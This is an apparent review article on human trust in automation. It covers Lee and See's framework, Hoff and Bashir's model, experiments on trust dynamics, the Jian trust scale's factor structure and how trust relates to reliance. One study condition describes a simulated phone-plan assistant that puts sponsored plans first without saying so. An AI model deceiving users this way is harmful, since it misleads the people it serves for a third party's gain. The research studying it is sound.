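# Models and measures of trust in automation after Lee and See

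## What is trust in automation, and what makes it vary?

Trust in automation is the attitude people hold toward machines that do part of a task for them, such as autopilots, collision warnings, diagnostic software and, more recently, AI systems that give advice. It is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, and it grew out of two opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost some of the benefit.

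In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See compared cases in which people relied on a machine too much or too little, and asked why they did. Much of the later work uses terms from their review. In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir published a model of what makes trust vary, based on experiments from the decade after that review. Many researchers measure trust with a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000.

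### Lee and See's framework

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person.

Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, but researchers had long disagreed about this. The most widely used definition at the time, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), made trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention. Other writers treated it as a behavior. Lee and See used a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior when circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude, and reliance, meaning the use of automation or action on its output, is the behavior. An operator may trust a controller, intend to use it, and still have no time to switch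 it on. Trust therefore guides reliance without determining it, and inferring trust from use risks mistaking the effects of workload or self-confidence for trust.

Three kinds of information support trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. An earlier theory held that these bases of trust develop in order, with faith in the machine's purpose coming last, but operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had that faith from the start.

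In this framework, trustworthiness is what the system can be relied on to do. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and that capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability and can lead to misuse, while distrust is trust that falls short of it and can lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if a large drop in the system's accuracy barely changes the person's trust. Specificity describes what the trust applies to. With high functional specificity, a pilot trusts one autopilot mode more than another, and with high temporal specificity, that trust changes as conditions change from moment to moment.

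### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

Hoff and Bashir reviewed 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013, which contained 127 studies. They included only experiments in which people used an automated system to reach a goal and researchers examined how trust, or a behavior tied to trust, related to another variable.

The kinds of automation used in those studies affect how widely the model applies. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a count in which 31 of the 127 studies used combat identification aids, 24 used aids for managing faults or monitoring tasks, and 11 used weapon detectors for luggage. The automation selected a decision for the person to accept or reject in 95 studies, and carried out the action itself in only five.

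From this material Hoff and Bashir separated three sources of variation in trust. The first, dispositional trust, is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. The evidence on some of these factors was thin. Pak and colleagues note that only eight of the 127 studies examined age, though older adults in them seemed to comply with automation and rely on it more than younger adults did. People disposed to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

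Situational trust depends on the circumstances of use. Hoff and Bashir divide the influences on it into external and internal factors. External factors include the type of task and the setting. *Trust in automated vehicles*, which applies the layers to driving, gives the maneuver, weather, light and road condition as examples. Internal factors are personal characteristics that change with the context, such as self-confidence at the task. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* adds mood, engagement and fatigue. Situational trust can therefore differ between two people with the same disposition, and it can change in one person from one occasion to the next.

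Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a particular system. Initial learned trust exists before first use and is based on the system's reputation and the person's experience with similar machines. Dynamic learned trust forms during use, as the person sees how reliable and predictable the system is. Design also affects dynamic trust, since a humanlike appearance or manner can raise it without any change in how well the machine works.

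The dynamic part of trust is a feedback loop. Trust influences whether a person relies on the system, relying on it lets them watch it perform, and what they see revises their trust before the next decision. Low trust can therefore sustain itself, because someone who switches a system off sees little of its performance and has little chance to learn that it has improved.

The measured correlation between trust and reliance is far from perfect, and Hoff and Bashir named four conditions that affect its strength. Two come from Lee and See, who held that trust guides reliance more when the automation is too complex to understand fully and when the situation is too novel for procedures to cover. The third is the operator's freedom to decide, since a worker ordered to use a system will use it whether or not they trust it. The fourth is whether operators can compare the automation's performance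 with their own manual performance. Without that comparison, it is hard for them to weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves. Earlier experiments had found that people chose automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and manual control when it did not.

### A month with a driver-assistance system

For example, a driver in her fifties buys a car that can steer and keep its distance on highways. She tends to trust machines, which is her dispositional trust. Her initial learned trust comes from a colleague's praise for the model and from the cruise control in her last car, which never failed her. On the first dry, bright morning, she switches the system on and keeps her hands close to the wheel.

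Her dynamic learned trust rises over the next two weeks of uneventful commuting. Then, driving home at dusk in heavy rain, she turns the system off because the situation has changed, though her experience of the system has not. With the system off, she learns nothing that evening about how it handles rain. If she had been tired and unsure of her own driving, she might have left it on in the same rain.

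In the third week, the car follows an old lane marking at some roadworks and she has to steer it back. Her trust drops. She may overgeneralize and stop using the system altogether, but if she draws the right lesson, she ends the month trusting it on open highway and distrusting it near roadworks. Lee and See would call this temporal specificity, because her trust shifts with the conditions that affect what the system can do.

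Now suppose the manufacturer changes the software at the end of the month, and the system becomes much better or much worse. The loop implies that her trust will rise or fall accordingly. Experiments testing whether people's trust does this have had mixed results.

### Does trust follow reliability?

The three layers sort the influences on trust but include no equation or weights, so the model does not predict how far the roadworks should lower the driver's trust, or how long her good disposition should limit the drop. This makes the model hard to refute, because some layer can account for whatever happens to her trust. Fixed weights might not exist anyway. When Pak and colleagues surveyed 146 cadets, students and older adults about written scenarios, trust depended on a combination of the technology's domain, its reliability, how much of the decision it took over, and which group was answering.

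Others have put numbers on the dynamic part. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people study 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, pick out the picture they had seen from a pair. Each participant chose, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, learned whether the final answer was correct, and rated their trust in the aid on a line that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but did not know the figure. The average change in trust from one trial to the next depended on more than the aid's advice:

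| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust nearly three times as much as a success raised it. Bad advice also lowered trust more when the person followed it and got the answer wrong (−5.0) than when they ignored it and were right (−3.7), although the advice was equally bad. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. Good advice raised trust more when it corrected someone's error than when it confirmed what they already thought. So people revised their trust in the right direction, but by amounts that depended partly on their own success or failure.

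The size of these steps did not differ reliably between the three groups. Trust ended lower with the less reliable aids because they failed more often. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. A rough calculation from the table suggests that gains and losses would cancel out with an aid that is right about 73% of the time. This is close to a rule of thumb in *Most people don't trust automation*, a Dalhousie University article about research there, which says that automation above 70% reliability can typically maintain some trust.

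Hoff and Bashir expected disposition to matter most before first use, but in this experiment a participant's propensity to trust machines still predicted trust after 40 trials. A propensity to trust people, however, is not reliably correlated with trust in a system. In *Do you still trust me?* (2020), by Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 49 students lent money to a human or robot partner who kept its promises for three rounds and then broke them. Dispositional trust predicted how the students' trust in their partner changed as the game went on.

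In the picture experiment, the aid's reliability stayed constant for each person. It is a harder test when reliability changes, as it does for the driver after the software change. A group at Dalhousie has run this test three times over 300 trials. Participants judged whether an image held more blue or more orange, with the colors split 51 to 49. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. In the first version, by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust declined in both groups, even though one group's aid was improving. Accuracy still rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggests that people kept using its advice.

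Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the design with a direct measure of reliance. Their 80 participants answered once before the advice and once after it. This let the researchers calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements with the aid in which the participant changed to its answer. Reliability changed by ten percentage points every 50 trials, and participants rated their trust every ten trials. This time trust did not change detectably in either group, but the switch fraction drifted up as the aid improved and down as it worsened. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, so the evidence for this effect is the difference between them.

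Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. That describes the data fairly, but the switching may reflect people's uncertainty about their own answers rather than an unspoken sense of the aid's quality. When an aid is always right, people disagree with it only when they are wrong, and they are probably unsure on those trials. With an aid that is right half the time, most disagreements occur when the person was right, and perhaps surer. People who switch whenever they feel unsure would then switch more often with the better aid, even if their view of the aid never changed.

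In both experiments, nobody told the participants whether they were right, so they had little basis for calibrating their trust. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the correct answer after every trial, but trust still did not follow changes in the aid's reliability. Those who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even though by the end it was no better than a coin toss. Their accuracy also fell and rose more steeply with the aid's reliability than the other group's did, which Holland and Neyedli read as a sign of complacency.

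A simple running total does not easily explain these results. At the step sizes in the table, 50 trials with an aid no better than a coin toss should have lowered a person's trust by more than 60 points. Differences between the experiments could explain some of the gap. Yang and colleagues asked for a rating straight after every outcome, which draws attention to the outcome, and most of their participants were in a laboratory, whereas Holland and Neyedli recruited online and asked every tenth trial. The steps may also shrink with experience, so that early performance sets the level of trust and later performance has less and less effect on it. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an average person's trust stabilizes over repeated interactions with the same automation. Both sets of results fit this account. People who use systems of different reliability end up with different levels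 of trust, while people whose system changes during use may not notice the change or may not revise their trust. For the driver, the first weeks with the car would then affect trust more than the software change.

### How people judge trustworthiness from cues

These participants could not observe reliability directly and had to infer it from individual recommendations, some right and some wrong. Lee and See's framework describes what information would support trust but largely leaves out how people make this inference. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of it, called the trustworthiness assessment model.

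One model distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which people infer from cues. A cue is any evidence a person might use, such as an accuracy figure in a manual, an error, the look of an interface, or a company logo. The model adapts psychological models of how people judge one another's personalities. In it, the accuracy of the judgment depends on four things: whether the cue is relevant to what the system can really do, whether it is available to the person, whether the person detects it, and whether the person utilizes it, which means interpreting it correctly and giving it the right weight.

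The scheme helps to locate a failure. In the Dalhousie experiments without feedback, the most relevant cue, whether the advice had been correct, was largely unavailable. With feedback, the cue was available on every trial and trust still did not change, so the failure must have been in detection or utilization. A humanlike voice, by contrast, is easy to detect and people give it weight, but it is a poor cue because any system can have one, whatever its abilities.

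Schlicker and colleagues also make trustworthiness relative to the person who judges it, because each person has individual standards for what a system must do. A novice who wants a diagnostic system to do better than they would alone may need only 85% accuracy, while an expert with the same aim may need 95%. Two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, may both require that a system classify melanoma with 90% accuracy. If it reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it is trustworthy only for the patient with light skin.

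This account differs from Lee and See's, which plots trust against a single scale of capability. It gets something right about the melanoma case. It also has the awkward implication, which Schlicker and colleagues accept, that a system becomes more trustworthy when its user lowers their standards. On this account, researchers can't assess calibration by comparing trust ratings with a single accuracy figure, because the right level of trust differs from user to user.

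Many cues come from other people. A developer tests a system and publishes some of the results, a certification body issues a label based partly on those results, a manager buys the product because of the label, and an employee sees that colleagues seem happy with it. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. They save effort, since few users could audit a system themselves, but each one reflects the standards of whoever produced it. A manager may be enthusiastic because the software saves money, and the colleague who praised the car to the driver before she first sat in it may never drive it near roadworks.

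The model is conceptual and, like Hoff and Bashir's, assigns no weights. It also doesn't settle exactly what a person is judging, which is harder to determine with generative AI. *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives* points out that someone using a chatbot may trust the agent, the organization behind it, a particular answer, or the sources within that answer. Even a person who knows that a system is right 95% of the time still has to decide whether the answer on the screen is one of the 5% that are wrong.

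## What does the Jian, Bisantz and Drury trust scale measure?

Researchers usually find out how much people trust a system by asking them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use a questionnaire. The most common one is the 12-item scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury (the Jian scale).

Earlier researchers had written trust questionnaires to suit whichever theory they held. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues instead set out to derive their scale's items from data. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), an Air Force report that preceded the 2000 journal article, they also set out to check two common assumptions: that distrust is the opposite of trust, and that people mean much the same by trust in a machine as by trust in a person.

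### From words to items

Jian, Bisantz and Drury first asked seven graduate students in linguistics or English to write down what trust and distrust meant to them. The students also marked each of 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The researchers added words from the students' descriptions and dropped words that most of the students found irrelevant or that the students disagreed about, which left 96. They kept "familiarity" because older questionnaires had included it, although the students had judged it unrelated to trust.

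Next, 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or distrust. There were six groups, because each group rated either trust or distrust, and did so in general, between people or in automated systems. The researchers then took 30 words from the two ends of these ratings, 15 that counted toward trust and 15 that counted against it.

Finally, 30 people rated how similar the words in each of the 435 possible pairs were, which took each person one to two hours. Only ten of the 30 rated the words with regard to trust between people and automated systems, which meant comparing pairs such as "love" and "sneaky" in that context. Jian and colleagues argued that ten were enough, because the average ratings hardly changed after the eighth or ninth person.

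A cluster analysis then arranged the words in a tree, joining the most similar words first and the resulting groups later. The number of groups depends on where the researcher cuts the tree. Jian and colleagues cut theirs to get about as many groups as an earlier analysis had suggested, and wrote one statement for each of the 12 groups. "Fidelity" and "loyalty" became a statement that the system is dependable. "Honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love" became a statement that it is reliable.

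Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales (2025) criticize this last step. Participants had rated words, but the finished scale consists of statements, and the researchers did not report how they turned the words into statements. It is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. The reviewers also noticed that the word groups behind the items seem to match the tree for trust between people, not the tree for machines. The 1998 report has the same mismatch, but the most likely cause is swapped captions. Its text places "suspicion" with "distrust" and "mistrust" in the tree for machines, but those words appear side by side only in the tree captioned as trust between people.

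The first five items are statements of distrust. They describe the system as deceptive, underhanded or likely to do harm, and the person as suspicious or wary of it. The other seven are statements of trust. They describe the person as confident in the system, able to trust it and familiar with it, and the system as dependable and reliable, having integrity and providing security. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

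The 1998 report gives no rule for combining the answers. It treats distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12 answers into a single trust score. Others average the trust and distrust items separately.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust lie at opposite ends of one dimension and need only one scale. They had compared each word's average rating from people judging its relation to trust with its average rating from people judging its relation to distrust. The two averages had a correlation of −.95 for both automated systems and trust between people, and −.96 for trust in general.

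This is a correlation across words. "Deception" counts toward distrust and against trust, "loyalty" does the reverse, and nearly every word on the list follows one of these patterns. So English speakers agree on which side each word belongs. But this is weak evidence about whether someone can both trust and distrust a particular system, because no participant judged a system, and each rated the words for either trust or distrust, not both. Words for happiness and sadness would probably give a similar correlation, yet people at a farewell party often feel both. Jian and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that trust and distrust are separate. They modeled their study on research into seating, which had found that comfort and discomfort were separate things rather than two ends of one scale.

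Jian, Bisantz and Drury did not validate the scale and asked others to do so. They suggested letting a system get worse and seeing whether people both relied on it less and rated it lower on the scale.

Most later tests have used factor analysis, which groups items that people answer similarly and explains each group by an unobserved variable, called a factor. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor, then measures how well that model reproduces the correlations in the answers.

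Spain, Bustamante and Bliss ran the first such test in 2008. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (2024), Wright, Fiore and colleagues analyzed answers from 60 students who did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the scale after each of three trials. A model with two correlated factors, trust and distrust, fit the answers better than a model with one factor or two uncorrelated factors. They also found the same two factors in 503 questionnaires from six US Army studies of people working with an autonomous agent. After they reversed the distrust items, the factors correlated at .56, or at .69 when they counted only one questionnaire from each of 91 people. They call the fit good, although the statistical test they report rejects an exact fit in both sets of data.

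Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the scale after each. One system behaved well and the other failed badly. The failing car approached a crosswalk, apparently without slowing for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

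| Fit index | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | at most .08 | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | at least .95 | .887 | .952 |

The two-factor model is clearly better, though by the RMSEA it still fits poorly. The loadings, which measure how strongly each item is tied to its factor, help to explain the difference:

| Item | Loading with one factor | Loading with two factors |
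|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | .59 | .74 (distrust) |
| 2. Underhanded | .48 | .68 (distrust) |
| 3. Suspicious of it | .66 | .82 (distrust) |
| 4. Wary of it | .75 | .82 (distrust) |
| 5. Harmful | .69 | .80 (distrust) |
| 6. Confident in it | .95 | .95 (trust) |
| 7. Provides security | .83 | .83 (trust) |
| 8. Has integrity | .74 | .75 (trust) |
| 9. Dependable | .94 | .95 (trust) |
| 10. Reliable | .96 | .96 (trust) |
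| 11. Can trust it | .95 | .95 (trust) |
| 12. Familiar with it | .49 | .49 (trust) |

The trust items load almost identically in the one-factor and two-factor models, while the distrust items load more strongly when they have their own factor. The single factor is in effect the trust factor, and the distrust items fit it badly. Familiarity fits badly in both models, which gives some support to the seven students' view of the word. It presumably fits badly because people can know a system well and still distrust it.

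Across all the videos, trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70. Part of this correlation comes from differences in AI quality between the videos, since almost anyone will trust a good chatbot more, and distrust it less, than one that can't compare two numbers. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes suggests a correlation nearer −.5 among people who saw AI of the same quality.

### One score or two?

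Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against combining the items into one score. For example, suppose two people rate the same chatbot. Person A answers 4 to every item. Person B answers 6 to all five distrust items, 5 to four of the trust items and 6 to the other three. Reverse-scoring the distrust items turns B's five 6s into 2s, so B's 12 answers add up to 48 and average 4.0, the same as A's. If the researcher scores trust and distrust separately, A has 4.0 for both, while B has 5.4 for trust and 6.0 for distrust.

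On Scharowski and colleagues' account, B may have good evidence for both attitudes, because B has seen the chatbot write fine poems and invent scientific references. Someone who scores low on both probably doesn't know the chatbot yet. A single score puts all these people near the middle of the scale, although a designer might want to treat them differently.

B's answers could also come from a tendency, which some people have, to agree with whatever statement they read. Questionnaire designers mix favorable and unfavorable items partly so that this tendency cancels out in the total, but it doesn't cancel out when trust and distrust are scored separately. Wright and colleagues deleted questionnaires as contradictory if at least three of the distrust answers were the same as at least four of the trust answers. B's answers fall one short of meeting that rule. Scharowski and colleagues might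 interpret them as mixed experience, while another team could discard them as careless.

The wording of the items could also have produced the two factors. On the Jian scale, every distrust item is unfavorable and every trust item is favorable, so an analysis of these 12 items can't separate a real difference between trust and distrust from a difference in how people respond to favorable and unfavorable statements. Questionnaires about usability and the look of websites have split into two factors in this way. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that, unlike in those cases, there is a theoretical reason to separate trust from distrust.

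They also report that the two scores relate differently to mood. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, and negative feelings at −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. This is weaker support than it looks, because the mood questionnaire also has separate favorable and unfavorable items, so a wording effect could produce the same pattern. A more informative test would add unfavorable items about performance, such as "The system often fails", and check whether they group with trust or with distrust.

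McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but kept the single score. In each of their first two studies, 270 people read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, that had served them well or badly. An exploratory analysis of the first study suggested two factors, with the wariness item loading on both. In a confirmatory analysis of the second, the two-factor model had a CFI of .96 and an RMSEA of .09. McGrath and colleagues did not report a one-factor model for comparison. They suggest that reversed wording may have caused the split, or that a broader attitude of trust underlies both factors.

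Their main argument for a single score is that the 12 items are highly consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was .94. But a questionnaire made of two correlated groups of items can easily reach a similar alpha, so the result does not establish that a single score is appropriate. Researchers lose nothing by publishing both scores, since readers can calculate the single score from them but cannot do the reverse.

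### What the scores pick up

The scale detects large differences between systems, however researchers score it. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, whether the AI behaved well or badly explained 45% of the variance in trust scores and 41% of the variance in distrust scores, while whether it was a car or a chatbot explained 1% or less of either. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, scores for the good and bad versions of each application differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. But the failures were obvious, and participants only watched or read about them, so we can't tell from these results whether the scale would detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%.

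Disposition sometimes affected the scores too. In the first of McGrath and colleagues' studies, people with a greater propensity to trust machines gave higher ratings to AI that had performed well, with correlations from .41 to .67. For AI that had performed badly, the correlations were between −.09 and .15 and not statistically significant.

Absolute scores are harder to interpret. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that at least 100 reports had used the original scale unaltered, and that it is skewed toward positive ratings. So an average of 5 out of 7 is not good evidence that people trust a system. Comparisons between groups are safer if the bias affects the groups equally.

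Twelve items also take too long to answer repeatedly during a task, so researchers typically give the scale only at the end. McGrath and colleagues therefore developed a three-item short form covering confidence in the system, its reliability, and whether the person can trust it. They chose these items mainly because answers to them correlated most strongly with the total score and with people's intention to use the AI. They then compared the short form with the full scale in two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants. The short form separated good assistants from bad ones at least as well as the full scale did, by 2.1 standard deviations versus 1.6 when the assistants differed in performance, and by 1.9 versus 1.8 when they differed in integrity.

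The short form has no distrust items, and leaving them out may affect the average score. An assistant that had recommended a poor phone plan averaged 2.66 on the short form and 3.45 on the full scale. The averages were closer, at 2.92 and 3.19, when the assistant had instead put sponsored plans first without saying so. People probably thought the first assistant was bad at its job but not deceptive. Several of the distrust items are about bad intent, so people would have given those items low ratings, which raised the full-scale score once they were reversed.

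### Comparison with a scale based on Lee and See

If the Jian scale measures trust as Lee and See understood it, its scores should agree with those from a questionnaire based on their theory. Chancey and colleagues made such a questionnaire in 2017 by adapting an older one about trust in computers so that its items covered performance, process and purpose. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed four experiments in which 129 students answered both questionnaires about an alarm system in a simple flight simulator.

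The Jian and Chancey scales were only weakly related. The Jian trust items predicted performance, process and purpose to a small or medium extent, and the distrust items predicted none of them. In three of the four experiments, the choice of questionnaire affected the findings. In one, a heavier workload lowered trust on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. In another, students doing three tasks at once reported more trust than students doing two, but only on the Jian scale.

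Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers should not base their arguments on Lee and See's theory and then measure trust with the Jian scale. The warning is reasonable, but the size of the disagreement may differ in other settings. All the students used the same kind of alarm system, so their opinions of it may not have varied much, and low variation tends to weaken correlations. We also can't tell from a weak correlation which questionnaire measures trust better.

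### Altered items and newer questionnaires

Researchers often change the Jian scale before they use it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications use altered versions of existing questionnaires, for instance with "the system" replaced by "the artificial intelligence". The name of a technology affects how people judge it, so a reworded scale needs to be tested again, but researchers rarely do this. Scharowski and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI", so strictly speaking their results apply to that version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian scale, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it.

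Other researchers write their own items. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) find it troubling that novices tend to use custom measures that nobody has validated. Their review identified 30 scales for trust in technology, as well as many single questions.

Some newer questionnaires cover things that the Jian scale leaves out. The Situational Trust Scale, for example, is meant to measure trust in a particular situation, which is the second layer in Hoff and Bashir's model. It has a six-item version for automated driving and an eight-item version for AI in general. But in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, its scores correlated at .85 with the Jian trust items. People who have just watched one short video may not distinguish their general trust in the system from their trust in it on that occasion.

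*Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) combines items from older scales into a questionnaire on several kinds of trust. Its items on "human-like trust" cover whether AI cares about people's well-being, keeps its promises and is honest about the information it holds. Others cover whether it does its job and whether people understand how it works. The items on understanding fill a gap in the Jian scale, where the closest item is about familiarity. Honesty is less new, because the Jian scale already had items on deception and underhandedness, though these probably suit a chatbot better than an autopilot.

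Most of these new items refer to "smart (AI) technology" in general, so someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but not to provide references has to give one answer for both.

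## Do people who report more trust rely more on automation?

On average, people who report more trust in an automated system rely on it only slightly more than people who report less. The link seems stronger when researchers follow the same people from one decision to the next. Its apparent strength also depends on how researchers measure reliance, because each of the usual measures misses part of it.

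### Ways of measuring reliance

| Measure | What researchers record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Whether, or for how long, a person switches the automation on | How closely they watch it while it runs |
| Compliance | How often they act on an alarm | Whether they would have acted without it |
| Reliance on silence | How often they take no action when there is no alarm | Whether they trusted the silence or were just busy |
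| Final agreement | How often their final answer matches the automation's | Whether the advice changed their answer |
| Switch fraction | How often they change to the automation's answer after first disagreeing | How they treat advice that they already agree with |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate) | How they treat advice that equals their own estimate |
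| Monitoring | How often or how long they look at the automation, usually from eye tracking | What they do about what they see |

Final agreement can be an especially misleading measure of reliance because it includes answers that matched the AI's from the start. Suppose a person answers 100 questions before seeing an AI's answers. They agree on 70, and the person switches to the AI's answer on 9 of the other 30. Final agreement is 79%, which looks like heavy reliance, but the switch fraction (the share of initial disagreements on which the person switched) is only 30%. Someone who initially agreed with the AI on 40 questions and switched on 39 of the other 60 would also end at 79%, with a switch fraction of 65%.

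Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. If someone first guesses 200, receives the advice 300 and settles on 225, the weight is 25 divided by 100, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. An average of 0.5 is ambiguous, because everyone may have moved halfway toward the advice, or half the people may have adopted it while the other half ignored it.

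Chatbots are harder to study this way because a long conversation rarely contains one clear recommendation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. People whose finished work contained more of the errors tended to skip the instructions and paste whole sections. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question before accepting the error anyway, which their finished work alone would not show.

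Logs of real conversations are also an incomplete record of checking. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to chatbot answers that contained something checkable. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. The logs don't show who opened a source or looked elsewhere, so some users who carried on may have checked the answer first.

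### Differences between people

People who report more trust in automation rely on it only slightly more, on average. Patton (2023), in the doctoral dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed experiments that measured trust by self-report and reliance by use, compliance or reliance on silence. The mean weighted correlation across people was .15, with a range from −.23 to .71, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the variance in reliance. Many researchers have used reliance as a stand-in for trust, which would be safe only if the two correlated strongly.

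The average comes from a small and uneven set of studies. Patton lists 25 correlations from ten papers. Weighting them by number of participants gives about .16, but one paper, by Chien and colleagues, accounts for half the weight. It contributes two correlations from 360 people and three more from groups of 120, who may be the same people. Without that paper, the weighted average is .10. The highest correlation, .71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six participants, so few that the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −.24 to .97. Another paper reported a value for its significant correlation but not for a nonsignificant one, which may have raised the average slightly.

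Noisy measurement could have lowered the average correlation, since a few ratings and a few decisions measure a person's trust and reliance imperfectly. But the noise is unlikely to hide a strong link. If both measures had a reliability of .7, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from .15 to only about .21.

Monitoring was more closely related to trust. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −.31, and Patton suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioral measure of trust. That average comes from three correlations in two studies with a total of 41 participants. Patton left out a study in which people clicked to reveal more information, because clicking takes more effort than glancing. In that study, more trusting people looked at more information, and including it changes the average to −.14. Some separate support comes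 from *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), which combined three experiments. People looked at the automation less when they trusted its performance more, but trust in its process or purpose made no detectable difference.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also found a low correlation between trust and reliance across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, it found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. Patton's dissertation had reported only that both tended to rise. A designer who makes a system more reliable may therefore see a large gain in surveyed trust but a smaller gain in use.

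### Changes within one person

Trust and reliance can be strongly linked within each person even when they are only weakly correlated across people. Suppose Ana rates her trust at 3 out of 10 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, and her switch fraction rises from 20% to 40%. Ben's ratings are 7 and 9, perhaps because he rates more generously, and his switch fraction also rises from 20% to 40%. Both rely more when they trust more, but comparing their averages would show no link, because Ben's average rating is twice Ana's while their average switch fractions are the same.

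Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured trust often enough to look for changes in it. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Two groups of 30 people answered school science questions, and 20 doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. The AI was right 71% of the time for the doctors and one science group. For the other science group, it was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

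People's trust ratings predicted whether they would switch to the AI's answer on the next problem if they disagreed with it, with correlations from .80 to .95. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

These correlations aren't comparable with Patton's .15, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, calculated the fraction of switches at each level of trust, and correlated the levels with the fractions. This averages away most of the unpredictability of single decisions. Suppose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the chance of switching rises steadily from 20% to 70%. Trust levels would then correlate perfectly with switch fractions, but ratings would correlate only about .32 with individual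 decisions. Pooling also mixes changes within people with differences between them, because a few distrustful participants may supply most of the low ratings. Still, each rating came before the decision it predicted, so the decision can't have caused the rating.

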